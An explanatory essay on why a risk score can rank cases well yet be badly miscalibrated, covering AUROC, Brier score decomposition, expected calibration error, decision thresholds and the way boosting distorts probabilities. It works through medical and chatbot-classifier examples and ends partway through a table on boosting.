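# Why a well-ranking risk score can still be badly miscalibrated

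## Ranking and calibration as two separate properties

A risk score is a number that a model gives to a case, meant to be higher when a given condition is more likely to hold. Doctors use risk scores to estimate how likely a tumour is to be malignant, banks how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent, and chatbot operators how likely a request is to seek forbidden help. A case is a positive if the condition holds and a negative if it doesn't. The share of positives in a population is its base rate, which doctors call prevalence. Many scores run from 0 to 1, so they look like probabilities even when they aren't accurate ones.

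People want a risk score to rank positives above negatives, which the statistical literature calls discrimination. Ranking depends only on the order of the cases, so scores of 0.2 and 0.3 rank two cases just as well as scores of 2 and 3,000. People also want the score to be calibrated, so that they can read it as a probability and expect 80% of the cases scored 0.8 to turn out positive.

Calibration is defined relative to a population. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) define a score as calibrated over a population if, among the members with score r, a fraction r are positive. They add that one score cannot in general be calibrated to different populations at once. For example, the fraction of cases scored 0.8 that are positive can differ between a cancer centre and a regional hospital because they see different patients. A score's development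 population is the set of cases on which developers built and tested it, and its deployment population is the set of cases on which people use it. A claim that a score is "calibrated" is incomplete if it names neither population.

### An example with three bands

Suppose a classifier sorts chatbot requests into low, medium and high bands. A positive is a request for help with something the operator forbids. Of the positives, 10% fall into the low band, 30% into the medium and 60% into the high. Of the negatives, 60% fall into the low band, 30% into the medium and 10% into the high. Suppose also that the classifier receives 10,000 requests, half of them positive.

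| Band | Positives | Negatives | All requests | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 14% |
| Medium | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 50% |
| High | 3,000 | 500 | 3,500 | 86% |

The last column shows the calibrated probabilities. If the classifier assigns 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86 to its bands, it is calibrated for these 10,000 requests, up to rounding. An even split is more like a deliberately balanced test set than real traffic, and at a base rate of 1% the same bands would need much lower probabilities.

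The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives above a cut-off against the share of negatives above it, for every possible cut-off. More intuitively, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) set out this interpretation for radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*.

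AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores tie)

Hanley and McNeil did the count for a reader who had rated 109 CT scans on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans formed 2,958 pairs. The score was 2,642 points out of 2,958, an AUROC of 0.893.

The chatbot example yields to the same treatment. Its 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives form 25 million pairs.

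- The positive sits in the higher band in 18 million pairs: 9 million with the positive in high and the negative in low, 4.5 million with high against medium, and 4.5 million with medium against low.
- Both sit in the same band in 5.25 million pairs: 1.5 million in low, 2.25 million in medium and 1.5 million in high.
- The negative sits in the higher band in the remaining 1.75 million.

Counting each tie as half adds 2.625 million, so the AUROC is 20.625 million divided by 25 million, or 0.825. The calculation does not use the values of the probabilities, 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86.

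### Correct on average, at each value, for each individual

"The probabilities are correct" can mean several things, some of them very weak. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues sort these meanings into four increasingly strict levels in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

Mean calibration requires only that the average score equal the base rate, so a score that ranks cases backwards can satisfy it. If the chatbot classifier's scores were reversed, with the low band getting 0.86 and the high band 0.14, the average would still equal the base rate of 0.50.

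Weak calibration adds a check on spread. The analyst takes the logit of each score, which is the log odds, log(p/(1−p)), and fits a straight line that predicts the logit of the observed risk from it. The scores pass if the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Scores that pass can still be miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues simulated a model that left out the log transformation that a skewed predictor needed. On the data used to build the model, the line had a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, as the fitting method guarantees, but a flexible curve through the same data showed the miscalibration.

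A risk score is moderately calibrated if, among cases with any given score, the share of positives equals that score. This is what "calibration" usually means, and what it means here when used alone.

Strong calibration requires the right probability for every combination of inputs. Suppose the chatbot classifier also receives the language of each request, and that 2,500 of the 3,500 requests in the high band are in English. Of these, 2,400 are positive, compared with 600 of the 1,000 requests in other languages. The band as a whole is 86% positive, so a score of 0.86 is correct on average, but it is too low for the English requests (96%) and much too high for the others (60%).

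Strong calibration is the level of the hierarchy closest to "correct for each individual", but it still describes groups, since people with identical inputs may differ in something that nobody recorded. It is also nearly impossible to achieve. In the simulations, four predictors with three values each made 81 combinations. A test set of 100 patients left many combinations with a single patient, whose observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 to test it, the observed rates still differed from the predicted risks, and near-perfect agreement required ten million patients for each step. Van Calster and colleagues therefore advise developers to aim for moderate calibration, arguing that pursuing strong calibration encourages overcomplicated models.

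### Neither property implies the other

Suppose all 10,000 chatbot requests get a score of 0.50. Half of them are positive, so the score is calibrated, including at the moderate level. Every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for coin flips. Weather forecasters call this the climatological forecast. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of a forecast that is perfectly calibrated but useless for decisions.

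Conversely, a score can rank perfectly and still be badly miscalibrated. If every positive gets 0.002 and every negative gets 0.001, the AUROC is 1. But the scores add up to an expected 15 positives among the 10,000 requests, when there are actually 5,000.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between ranking and calibration with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in a sample of 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then have a stated risk above 1%, although 49% of them had a malignant tumour.

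Some risk scores are calibrated nearly as badly as that version of ADNEX, even though nobody distorted them deliberately. Cruz and colleagues had language models predict from ten census features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and used the probabilities assigned to the two answers as risk scores. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, computed in ten bins. The results below compare two of their language models with a plain logistic regression trained on 1.5 million census records.

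| Model | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Gemma ranked people better than the regression did, but when Cruz and colleagues applied a cutoff of 0.5, its predictions were correct about half as often as the regression's, because it gave high scores to practically everyone. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show clearly that a model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. The regression had the reverse pattern, with weaker ranking but sound probabilities. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) reports the same pattern in a wider comparison of classifiers, where logistic regression and support vector machines gave well-calibrated probabilities but placed between 15th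 and 17th on AUROC.

### When the order is enough

Miscalibration sometimes does no harm. Suppose the chatbot's operator employs reviewers who can read 100 requests a day. It makes sense to give them the 100 with the highest scores, and dividing every score by 100 would select the same requests. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) calls these top-K decisions. Because the number of places is fixed, as with beds in an intensive care unit, selection depends on how a case ranks against the others.

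Even here AUROC is a rough guide, because it counts all pairs, including those far below the cutoff. Flores and colleagues recommend measuring performance at the quota if it is known in advance, and using AUROC if the quota varies. In the three-band example, the reviewers would have to draw their 100 requests from the 3,500 in the high band, and could expect about 86 of them to be positive. That expected share is itself a calibrated probability. The reviewers can use the ranking to decide whom to review first, but not to judge whether 100 reviews are too few.

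The predicted probability itself matters when each case is decided separately, with no quota to fill. For example, a couple considering fertility treatment want to know their own chance of having a child, and their rank among patients doesn't tell them that. The probability also matters for estimating total expected harm, which is the sum of each case's probability multiplied by its harm. Mean calibration is enough to get this total right if every case carries the same harm, but if a few cases carry most of the harm, the probabilities for those cases have to be right.

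### From the costs of errors to a threshold

The commonest use of the number is to act whenever the risk exceeds some threshold, and the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a negative (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a positive (a false negative), each counted relative to the right action on the same case. For a case with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good when the first is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

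p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule in a general form and concludes that it can be right to act as if the less probable possibility were true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from someone's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues cite a common threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries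 gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

In the chatbot example, if a missed positive is four times as bad as a wrongly blocked request, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the operator should block the medium and high bands. Counting the errors among the 10,000 requests confirms this.

| Policy | Wrongly blocked | Missed positives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
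| Block high | 500 | 2,000 | 8,500 |
| Block medium and high | 2,000 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Block everything | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

If the classifier assigns 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40 to its bands instead of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86, their order and the AUROC of 0.825 stay the same. But an operator who applies the 20% threshold will now block only the high band, which raises the cost from 4,000 to 8,500. That is worse than ignoring the classifier and blocking everything. Van Calster and colleagues prove in their hierarchy paper that decisions based on a moderately calibrated score are, on average, never worse than acting on everybody or on nobody.

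*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using results from a validation on two million British patients. NICE Framingham had a marginally higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

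For a single decision at a fixed threshold, the score only needs to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true risk, as Flores and colleagues note in their clinical paper. At a threshold of 20%, scores of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.99 would lead the chatbot's operator to the correct policy. But if the operator later decides that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold falls to 10%. The low band, with its true risk of 14%, should then be blocked too, but its score of 0.05 keeps it below the threshold.

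Another option is to ignore the formula and choose the cut-off that performs best on labelled cases. Elkan suggests this for models that rank well but give poor probabilities. It works, but finding the cut-off that corresponds to a true risk of 20% still amounts to recalibrating the score at that point, and it requires labelled cases from the population in question.

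## Why AUROC does not register wrong probabilities

AUROC only compares scores within pairs of cases, so a developer can make a calibrated score badly miscalibrated, or the reverse, without changing AUROC, as long as the cases stay in the same order.

### The proof

Suppose we replace every score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function, meaning that g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. In any pair of one positive and one negative case, the case with the higher score still has the higher score, and tied cases stay tied. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it does not change.

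The whole ROC curve stays the same too. Each point on it corresponds to a cut-off t. Since s > t exactly when g(s) > g(t), the cut-off g(t) selects the same cases from the new scores as t did from the old ones, and so gives the same point. The new curve has no extra points, because a cut-off between two neighbouring new scores splits the cases just as a cut-off between the corresponding old scores did. For this reason, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes ROC curves as showing potential predictive power.

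In the chatbot example, any three increasing numbers for the bands give an AUROC of 0.825, but only one such set is calibrated.

The proof holds only if g is strictly increasing. A function that is only non-decreasing never reverses a pair, but it can give two different scores the same value, and the pair then counts as half, however it was ranked before. Suppose the chatbot's operator merges the medium and high bands. Positives then outscore negatives in 54% of pairs and tie with them in 42%, so AUROC falls from 0.825 to 0.75. Merging two bands can also raise AUROC if they were in the wrong order. Isotonic regression, one of the recalibration methods discussed later, creates ties like these. Rounding does too, so a function that is strictly increasing in theory can still produce ties on a computer if it pushes many scores so close to 1 that they round to the same number.

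### The same ranking with a much worse Brier score

Suppose the classifier assigns 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 to its bands instead of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86. It then gives each request in the low band a 90% probability of being positive, although only 14% of them are. The bands keep their order, so AUROC is still 0.825.

The Brier score does change. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative), so lower is better. In the low band, for example, the new probabilities are off by 0.10 for 500 positives and by 0.90 for 3,000 negatives, and the squared errors add up to 2,435.

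| Band | Squared errors with 0.14, 0.50, 0.86 | Squared errors with 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 428.6 | 2,435.0 |
| Medium | 750.0 | 1,357.5 |
| High | 428.6 | 490.4 |
| Total | 1,607.2 | 4,282.9 |
| Brier score (total ÷ 10,000) | 0.161 | 0.428 |

Giving every request a probability of 0.50 would produce a Brier score of 0.25. By this measure, the new probabilities are worse than having no classifier, even though the ranking is as good as before.

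A short piece of algebra shows where the increase comes from. Take a group of cases that all have the stated probability p, and let o be the share of them that are positive. Their mean squared error is

o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o).

The term (p − o)² penalizes miscalibration. The term o(1 − o) remains even when p is exactly right, because the group still contains both positives and negatives. The sum is lowest at p = o, so the Brier score is a proper score, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability.

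Now average over all groups, writing w for each group's share of the cases and b for the base rate. The result is a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² − Σ w(o − b)² + b(1 − b)

Murphy calls the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share of positives, so despite its name, a high value is bad. Resolution is high when the share of positives differs a lot between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

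| Probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14, 0.50, 0.86 | 0.0000 | 0.0893 | 0.2500 | 0.1607 |
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.2676 | 0.0893 | 0.2500 | 0.4283 |

The whole increase is in reliability, because the stated probability p appears in no other term. Resolution depends on which cases share a score and how many of them are positive, and a strictly increasing function keeps those groups together, so resolution stays the same. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses the same fact for continuous scores. Any one-to-one change of the scores changes only the calibration term, so the difference in Brier score between two such versions equals the difference in their squared calibration error.

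Real forecasts can also discriminate almost equally well but differ in calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined day-ahead probabilities of solar flares that four institutes issued in 2016 and 2017. They used a version of Murphy's decomposition that replaces fixed groups with isotonic regression. The forecasts from Belgium's Royal Observatory and Trinity College Dublin had discrimination scores of 0.053 and 0.052, and Brier scores of 0.172 and 0.193. Miscalibration accounted for 0.020 of the 0.021 difference in Brier score.

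### What AUROC describes instead

If AUROC does not depend on the stated probabilities, it is fair to ask whose performance it measures. In their clinical paper, Flores and colleagues answer that it measures the performance of an ideally calibrated version of the score. They prove that the AUROC of a calibrated score is an average accuracy, taken over imaginary populations with different base rates. (Their formula as printed has an extra factor of ½, which can't be right, since it would give a perfect score an AUROC of 0.5.)

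AUROC is the average accuracy over all random picks of a request from a population that is half positive. For each pick, we imagine a population with the base rate at which requests in the picked request's band would be positive exactly half the time. We then work out the correct probability for every band at that base rate, flag each request that is more likely positive than not, and record the accuracy.

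| Band picked | Chance of picking it | Imagined base rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 86% | 0.857 |
| Medium | 30% | 50% | 0.750 |
| High | 35% | 14% | 0.857 |

The weighted average is 0.825, as it should be. But the accuracies in the table are for an operator who already knows the right probabilities. An operator who treated the scores 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as probabilities and flagged everything above 0.5 would flag all 10,000 requests and be right half the time. Someone using the calibrated probabilities would be right 75% of the time.

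Flores and colleagues built on work by the statistician David Hand, who showed in 2009 that the AUROC of a calibrated classifier is also an average of cost-weighted errors. The weight on each ratio of costs depends on the classifier's scores, so two classifiers are averaged under different assumptions about what errors cost, even though those costs depend on the hospital or the chatbot, not on the model. Hand calls this absurd. Dimitriadis and colleagues think later work that represents AUROC differently somewhat weakens his objection, but they still conclude that AUROC is unsuitable as a general measure of performance.

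Van Calster and colleagues, in their guidance on performance measures, see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They point out that it has a clear meaning as a measure of discrimination and was not designed to reflect the costs of errors. They also say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. These positions differ less than they seem to. AUROC does not have to be read as an average cost, and Hanley and McNeil's pairwise interpretation involves no costs. The mistake is to take an AUROC of 0.91 as evidence that the probabilities, or the decisions based on them, are good.

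Flores and colleagues give an example in which comparing AUROCs is misleading. They examined APACHE IV, a score for the risk of dying in hospital, in a public sample of intensive-care records. AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, which would suggest that the score served them better, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and had almost no calibration error for Caucasian patients. The sample contains few deaths among African American patients, and Flores and colleagues say that it is too small to support conclusions about the full dataset.

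### Precision-recall curves have the same limitation

When positives are rare, many researchers distrust AUROC and report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of positives among the cases above a cut-off, and recall is the share of all positives that lie above it. McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(t) the share of negatives above t, and b the base rate. Then, for scores without ties,

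AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)].

Apart from the base rate, both formulas contain only shares of cases above a cut-off. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores and the cut-off leaves these shares unchanged, so AUPRC cannot detect wrong probabilities any better than AUROC can.

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the base rate. For the three bands, average precision, the usual approximation to AUPRC, is 0.77 when half the requests are positive and 0.04 when 1% are, while AUROC is 0.825 in both cases. Average precision falls to 0.04 whether the bands carry correct probabilities or 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, so the drop is not evidence of a fault in the classifier.

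McDermott and colleagues also dispute the broader claim that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that researchers often made the claim without a citation, or cited papers that did not argue for it. They show that the two measures differ in which mistakes count most. Swapping two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a chemist who can test only the most promising molecules, but is a poor fit for a cancer screening programme, where the serious mistakes are positives with low scores.

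This emphasis on the top can also favour some groups over others. In a simulation with two groups whose base rates were 5% and 1%, selecting changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking in the group with the higher base rate, and in one version it made the ranking in the other group worse. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups' base rates were close, and clearer where they were further apart.

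### Counts, intercepts and slopes

The simplest measure that, unlike AUROC, responds to wrong probabilities is the ratio of observed to expected positives, where the expected number is the sum of the stated probabilities. When the chatbot classifier states probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, it predicts 9,465 positives among 10,000 requests. The actual number is 5,000, so the ratio is 0.53. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had an AUROC of 0.91, but Van Calster and colleagues report a ratio of 1.23, meaning that the sample had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

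A ratio of 1 between the average prediction and the event rate establishes only mean calibration, the weakest level of calibration. A developer learns little from it when the test cases come from the same population as the training cases, because the two will match anyway, as Van Calster and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper.

The calibration intercept measures the same overall error on the logit scale. To estimate it, the analyst fits a logistic model that adds one constant to every logit without changing the spread. For the chatbot's inflated probabilities, the constant is about −3.2, so the stated odds are too high by a factor of roughly 25. The calibration slope measures the spread and is about 1.4 here. A slope above 1 indicates that the probabilities are too close together, which is correct in this case because the classifier has squeezed three very different bands into the range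 from 0.90 to 0.99.

ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its probabilities were too low overall but had about the right spread. Researchers developed a model for obstructive coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. There it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its risks were too high on average and too extreme.

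In the chatbot example, a miscalibrated score can also pass both checks. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.204, 0.400 and 0.881 to its bands. The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, up to rounding, and the expected number of positives is 5,000. But half the requests in the medium band are positive, not 40%. The scores are too high in the lowest and highest bands and too low in the medium band, so the errors balance, and no straight line can fit that pattern.

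### Reliability curves

A reliability curve, also called a calibration plot, plots the observed share of positives against the predicted probability, so a calibrated score lies along the diagonal. The curve for ADNEX was above the diagonal over almost the whole range, which means the model underestimated the risk there.

With three bands, the curve has three points. With a continuous score, few cases share exactly the same value, so the analyst has to pool cases with similar scores. The traditional way is to divide the cases into five or ten groups and plot one point for each. But the plot depends on where the analyst sets the boundaries, and a group can contain cases with very different probabilities. A smooth curve through the individual cases avoids the boundaries but requires the analyst to choose a smoothing method.

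Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend an isotonic curve, which needs neither choice. The procedure sorts the cases by score and puts each in its own group, so every observed share of positives is 0 or 1. Whenever a group has a higher share than the next group up, the procedure merges the two, until the shares never fall from one group to the next. For example, outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, in order of score, become shares of 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1. Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal that would contain 90% of the curves from a calibrated forecast, to help readers distinguish miscalibration from chance.

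The isotonic curve does not need bins because it assumes that risk never falls as the score rises. If risk does fall over some range of scores, the curve is flat there and hides the drop.

### Expected calibration error and its bins

The expected calibration error summarizes the curve in one number. For the inflated chatbot probabilities, it is 0.35 × 0.757 + 0.30 × 0.450 + 0.35 × 0.133, or 0.447. This measures their error correctly because the classifier has only three possible scores, so each band is its own bin and no error is lost in binning.

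Calibration error is harder to measure for continuous scores. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning these scores can lower the measured error but never raise it. The error falls when overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. For example, the probabilities 0.204, 0.400 and 0.881 have an error of zero as a single bin and 0.06 as three bins. When all the errors go in the same direction, as with 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, even a single bin gives the full error.

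Kumar and colleagues show that for any set of bins, there is a population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In a simple example with one bin, the scores are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, every case below 0.50 is positive, and every case above it is negative. The average score is 0.50 and half the cases are positive, so the binned error is 0. But the true frequency at any exact score is either 0 or 1, so each score is off by about 0.50.

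This population is artificial, and an AUROC of 0 would reveal the problem because all its positives score below its negatives. An isotonic curve would not reveal it, because the curve would be flat at 0.50. With more bins, the construction repeats the same pattern inside each one. A finite number of bins can therefore only give a lower bound on the error, unless the analyst assumes that the true risk changes smoothly with the score.

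Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling, then measured its root-mean-square calibration error on 25,000 ImageNet images. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and at least twice that with more bins. They saw the same increase on ImageNet with the ordinary ECE, but their ECE results on a smaller image collection were inconclusive.

Using a huge number of bins creates the opposite problem, because chance pushes the estimate up. In a bin of 100 cases whose true risk is 50%, the observed share will differ from 50% by about four percentage points on average. ECE counts that difference as error even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and because it adds up absolute gaps, the chance errors don't cancel across bins. For the squared version of the error, Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the amount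 expected from chance. They prove that the number of cases it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the number needed by the usual estimator grows with the number of bins.

A published ECE can be too low because of wide bins or too high because of sparse ones, and ECEs from two papers with different bins may not be comparable. In a review quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not.

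Even a correctly calculated low ECE does not show that a score is useful. The constant score of 0.50 has an ECE of exactly zero, however the predictions are binned, so a developer who chose models by ECE alone would choose it over a useful classifier with an ECE of 0.01.

### Proper scores and the cost of decisions

Proper scores measure resolution as well as calibration, so the constant 0.50 scores worse than the calibrated bands, with a Brier score of 0.25 compared with 0.161. Log loss, another proper score, is the average across all cases of −log(p) for positives and −log(1 − p) for negatives. It is 0.495 for the calibrated bands, 0.693 for the constant and 1.386 for the inflated probabilities.

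A proper score combines discrimination and calibration, so a poor score can result from a weakness in either. Among the solar flare forecasts, those from the Korean Space Weather Agency had half the miscalibration of the Belgian ones, 0.007 against 0.014, but a worse Brier score because they discriminated less well. Assessing calibration therefore requires looking at the score's components separately.

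The Brier score also depends on the base rate. Predicting the base rate for every case scores 0.25 when half the cases are positive and 0.0099 when 1% are. A Brier score of 0.01 can therefore look impressive even when the model does no better than this constant forecast. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the model's Brier score by that of the constant forecast and subtracting the result from 1. It is 0.36 for the calibrated bands and −0.71 for the inflated probabilities, where the negative value means that the constant forecast would have done better.

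Proper scores can also rank the same forecasts differently. The Dublin flare forecasts had a slightly worse Brier score than the Korean ones, but the Korean log loss was infinite, because log loss puts no limit on the penalty when an event forecast as impossible happens. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain such differences through decision thresholds. Every proper score is a weighted average of the losses from acting at each threshold from 0 to 1. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and log loss gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. They suggest plotting the loss at each threshold instead. In that plot, the Dublin forecasts served users better at thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean forecasts did so at thresholds above 0.50.

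If the threshold is known, net benefit directly measures performance at that threshold. It is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus t/(1 − t) times the share that are false positives, where t is the threshold. At the chatbot's 20% threshold, an operator using the calibrated bands blocks medium and high, for a net benefit of 0.45 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.40. An operator using the inflated probabilities blocks everything, for a net benefit of only 0.375. Plotting net benefit over a range of plausible thresholds gives a decision curve.

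More familiar measures can get worse when the probabilities improve. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, every strictly proper score improved, while most summary measures of classification at the 10% threshold, a group that includes accuracy and F1, got markedly worse. ADNEX had been underestimating risk, so the corrected probabilities put more women above 10%. This led to fewer missed tumours and more false alarms. Accuracy counts both errors equally, whereas a threshold of 10% implies that a missed tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

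### What researchers should publish, and what they do publish

No single one of these measures is enough, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend a set. After comparing 32 measures, they consider four items essential:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, preferably smoothed
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, shown separately for positives and negatives

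The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same recommendation, which does not include ECE. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot because one model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others, which a single number doesn't show. Dimitriadis and colleagues arrive at a similar set from weather and economic forecasting: a reliability curve, a ROC curve and a plot of cost by threshold.

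Flores and colleagues object to reporting AUROC and a calibration measure side by side because the two come in different units. A reader can't tell whether a gain of 0.02 in AUROC makes up for an increase of 0.02 in ECE. They propose a single proper score that averages net benefit over a range of base rates the user considers realistic. That makes the trade-off explicit, but the user has to supply the range and the cost of errors. This seems a good solution for someone choosing between two models for a known purpose. A paper about a new model usually has readers with many different purposes, and the separate plots are more useful to them.

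Much of the medical literature falls well short of either proposal. Three systematic reviews from 2026 and one from December 2024 counted how many studies reported calibration.

| Subject of the review | Studies | Reported calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 12 |
| Sepsis after abdominal surgery | 45 | 9 |
| Treatment outcomes in psychiatry | 28 | 11 |
| Frailty in older adults with diabetes | 24 | 20 |

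The kidney figures come from *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. In its count, calibration often appeared in studies with stronger validation in other respects, which suggests that the models with published calibration are not typical. The sepsis figures come from *Before Sepsis Strikes* and count only explicit calibration analyses; three more studies gave some related information. The psychiatric review, *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, included only models tested on external data, where calibration matters most. Even so, 16 of its 28 studies reported discrimination alone, and none reported calibration alone.

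A model reported without a calibration plot may still be well calibrated, but a reader can't tell from its AUROC. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a comparison of modelling methods for deep vein thrombosis, found that methods with similar AUROCs differed substantially in calibration.

The frailty review, *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*, is the exception, as only four of its studies left out calibration. Of the 20 that reported it, two gave only the P value of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, and another 14 gave that P value with a plot. The test groups cases by predicted risk and checks whether chance could explain the gaps between predictions and outcomes. Its result depends on the size of the study, so a badly calibrated model can pass in a small study and a nearly perfect one can fail in a large enough one.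 Van Calster and colleagues advise against using the test because the P value doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

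## How training distorts probabilities and keeps the order

A score can be miscalibrated even on new cases from the very population that supplied its training data. This may seem odd, because developers train many models to minimize log loss, which is a proper score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the lowest log loss would indeed belong to the true probabilities. But some learning methods minimize a different loss or assume things about the data that are false, and a flexible model can fit its training cases much better than it fits new ones. Such faults can change the numbers a great deal while barely affecting their order. (Training on artificially balanced classes also distorts the numbers, but that is a change in the base rate.)

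### Boosting and support vector machines

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight yes-or-no problems. Every model was trained on 4,000 cases, and its calibration was checked on thousands more from the same source. Boosted decision trees gave scores near the middle of the range and hardly any near 0 or 1. On seven of the eight problems, their reliability curve was S-shaped. Cases scored somewhat above the middle were positive much more often than their scores implied, and cases scored somewhat below it were positive much less often. Support vector machines had the same fault.

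The boosting method here, AdaBoost, trains a long series of simple classifiers. After each round, it gives more weight to the training cases that the latest classifier got wrong. Each classifier gets a voting weight that depends on its accuracy. A case's score is the share of the total voting weight held by classifiers that label it positive.

That share looks like a probability, but it isn't one. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, draw on a result by the statisticians Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani. If F is the weight of the votes for "positive" minus the weight of the votes against, AdaBoost's loss is lowest when F is half the logit of the true probability p:

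F = ½ log(p/(1 − p))

Suppose the voting weights add up to 10. A case with a true probability of 0.99 should have F = 2.3, so the vote is 6.15 to 3.85 and the score is about 0.61. A case with a true probability of 0.01 gets about 0.39. The order is right, but the scores are much too close together. More rounds of boosting add more voting weight, which moves the scores even closer together. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana saw the scores gather around the middle as boosting went on.

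If F is half the logit, then doubling F and converting the result to a probability should correct the distortion. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tried this and also tried a version of boosting that minimizes log loss directly. The table gives the average log loss on the eight problems for boosted stumps (trees with a single split) and boosted full trees. These losses seem to use base-2 logarithms, so they aren't comparable with those given earlier.

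| Method | Stumps | Full trees |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost's share of votes | 0.607 | 0.484 |
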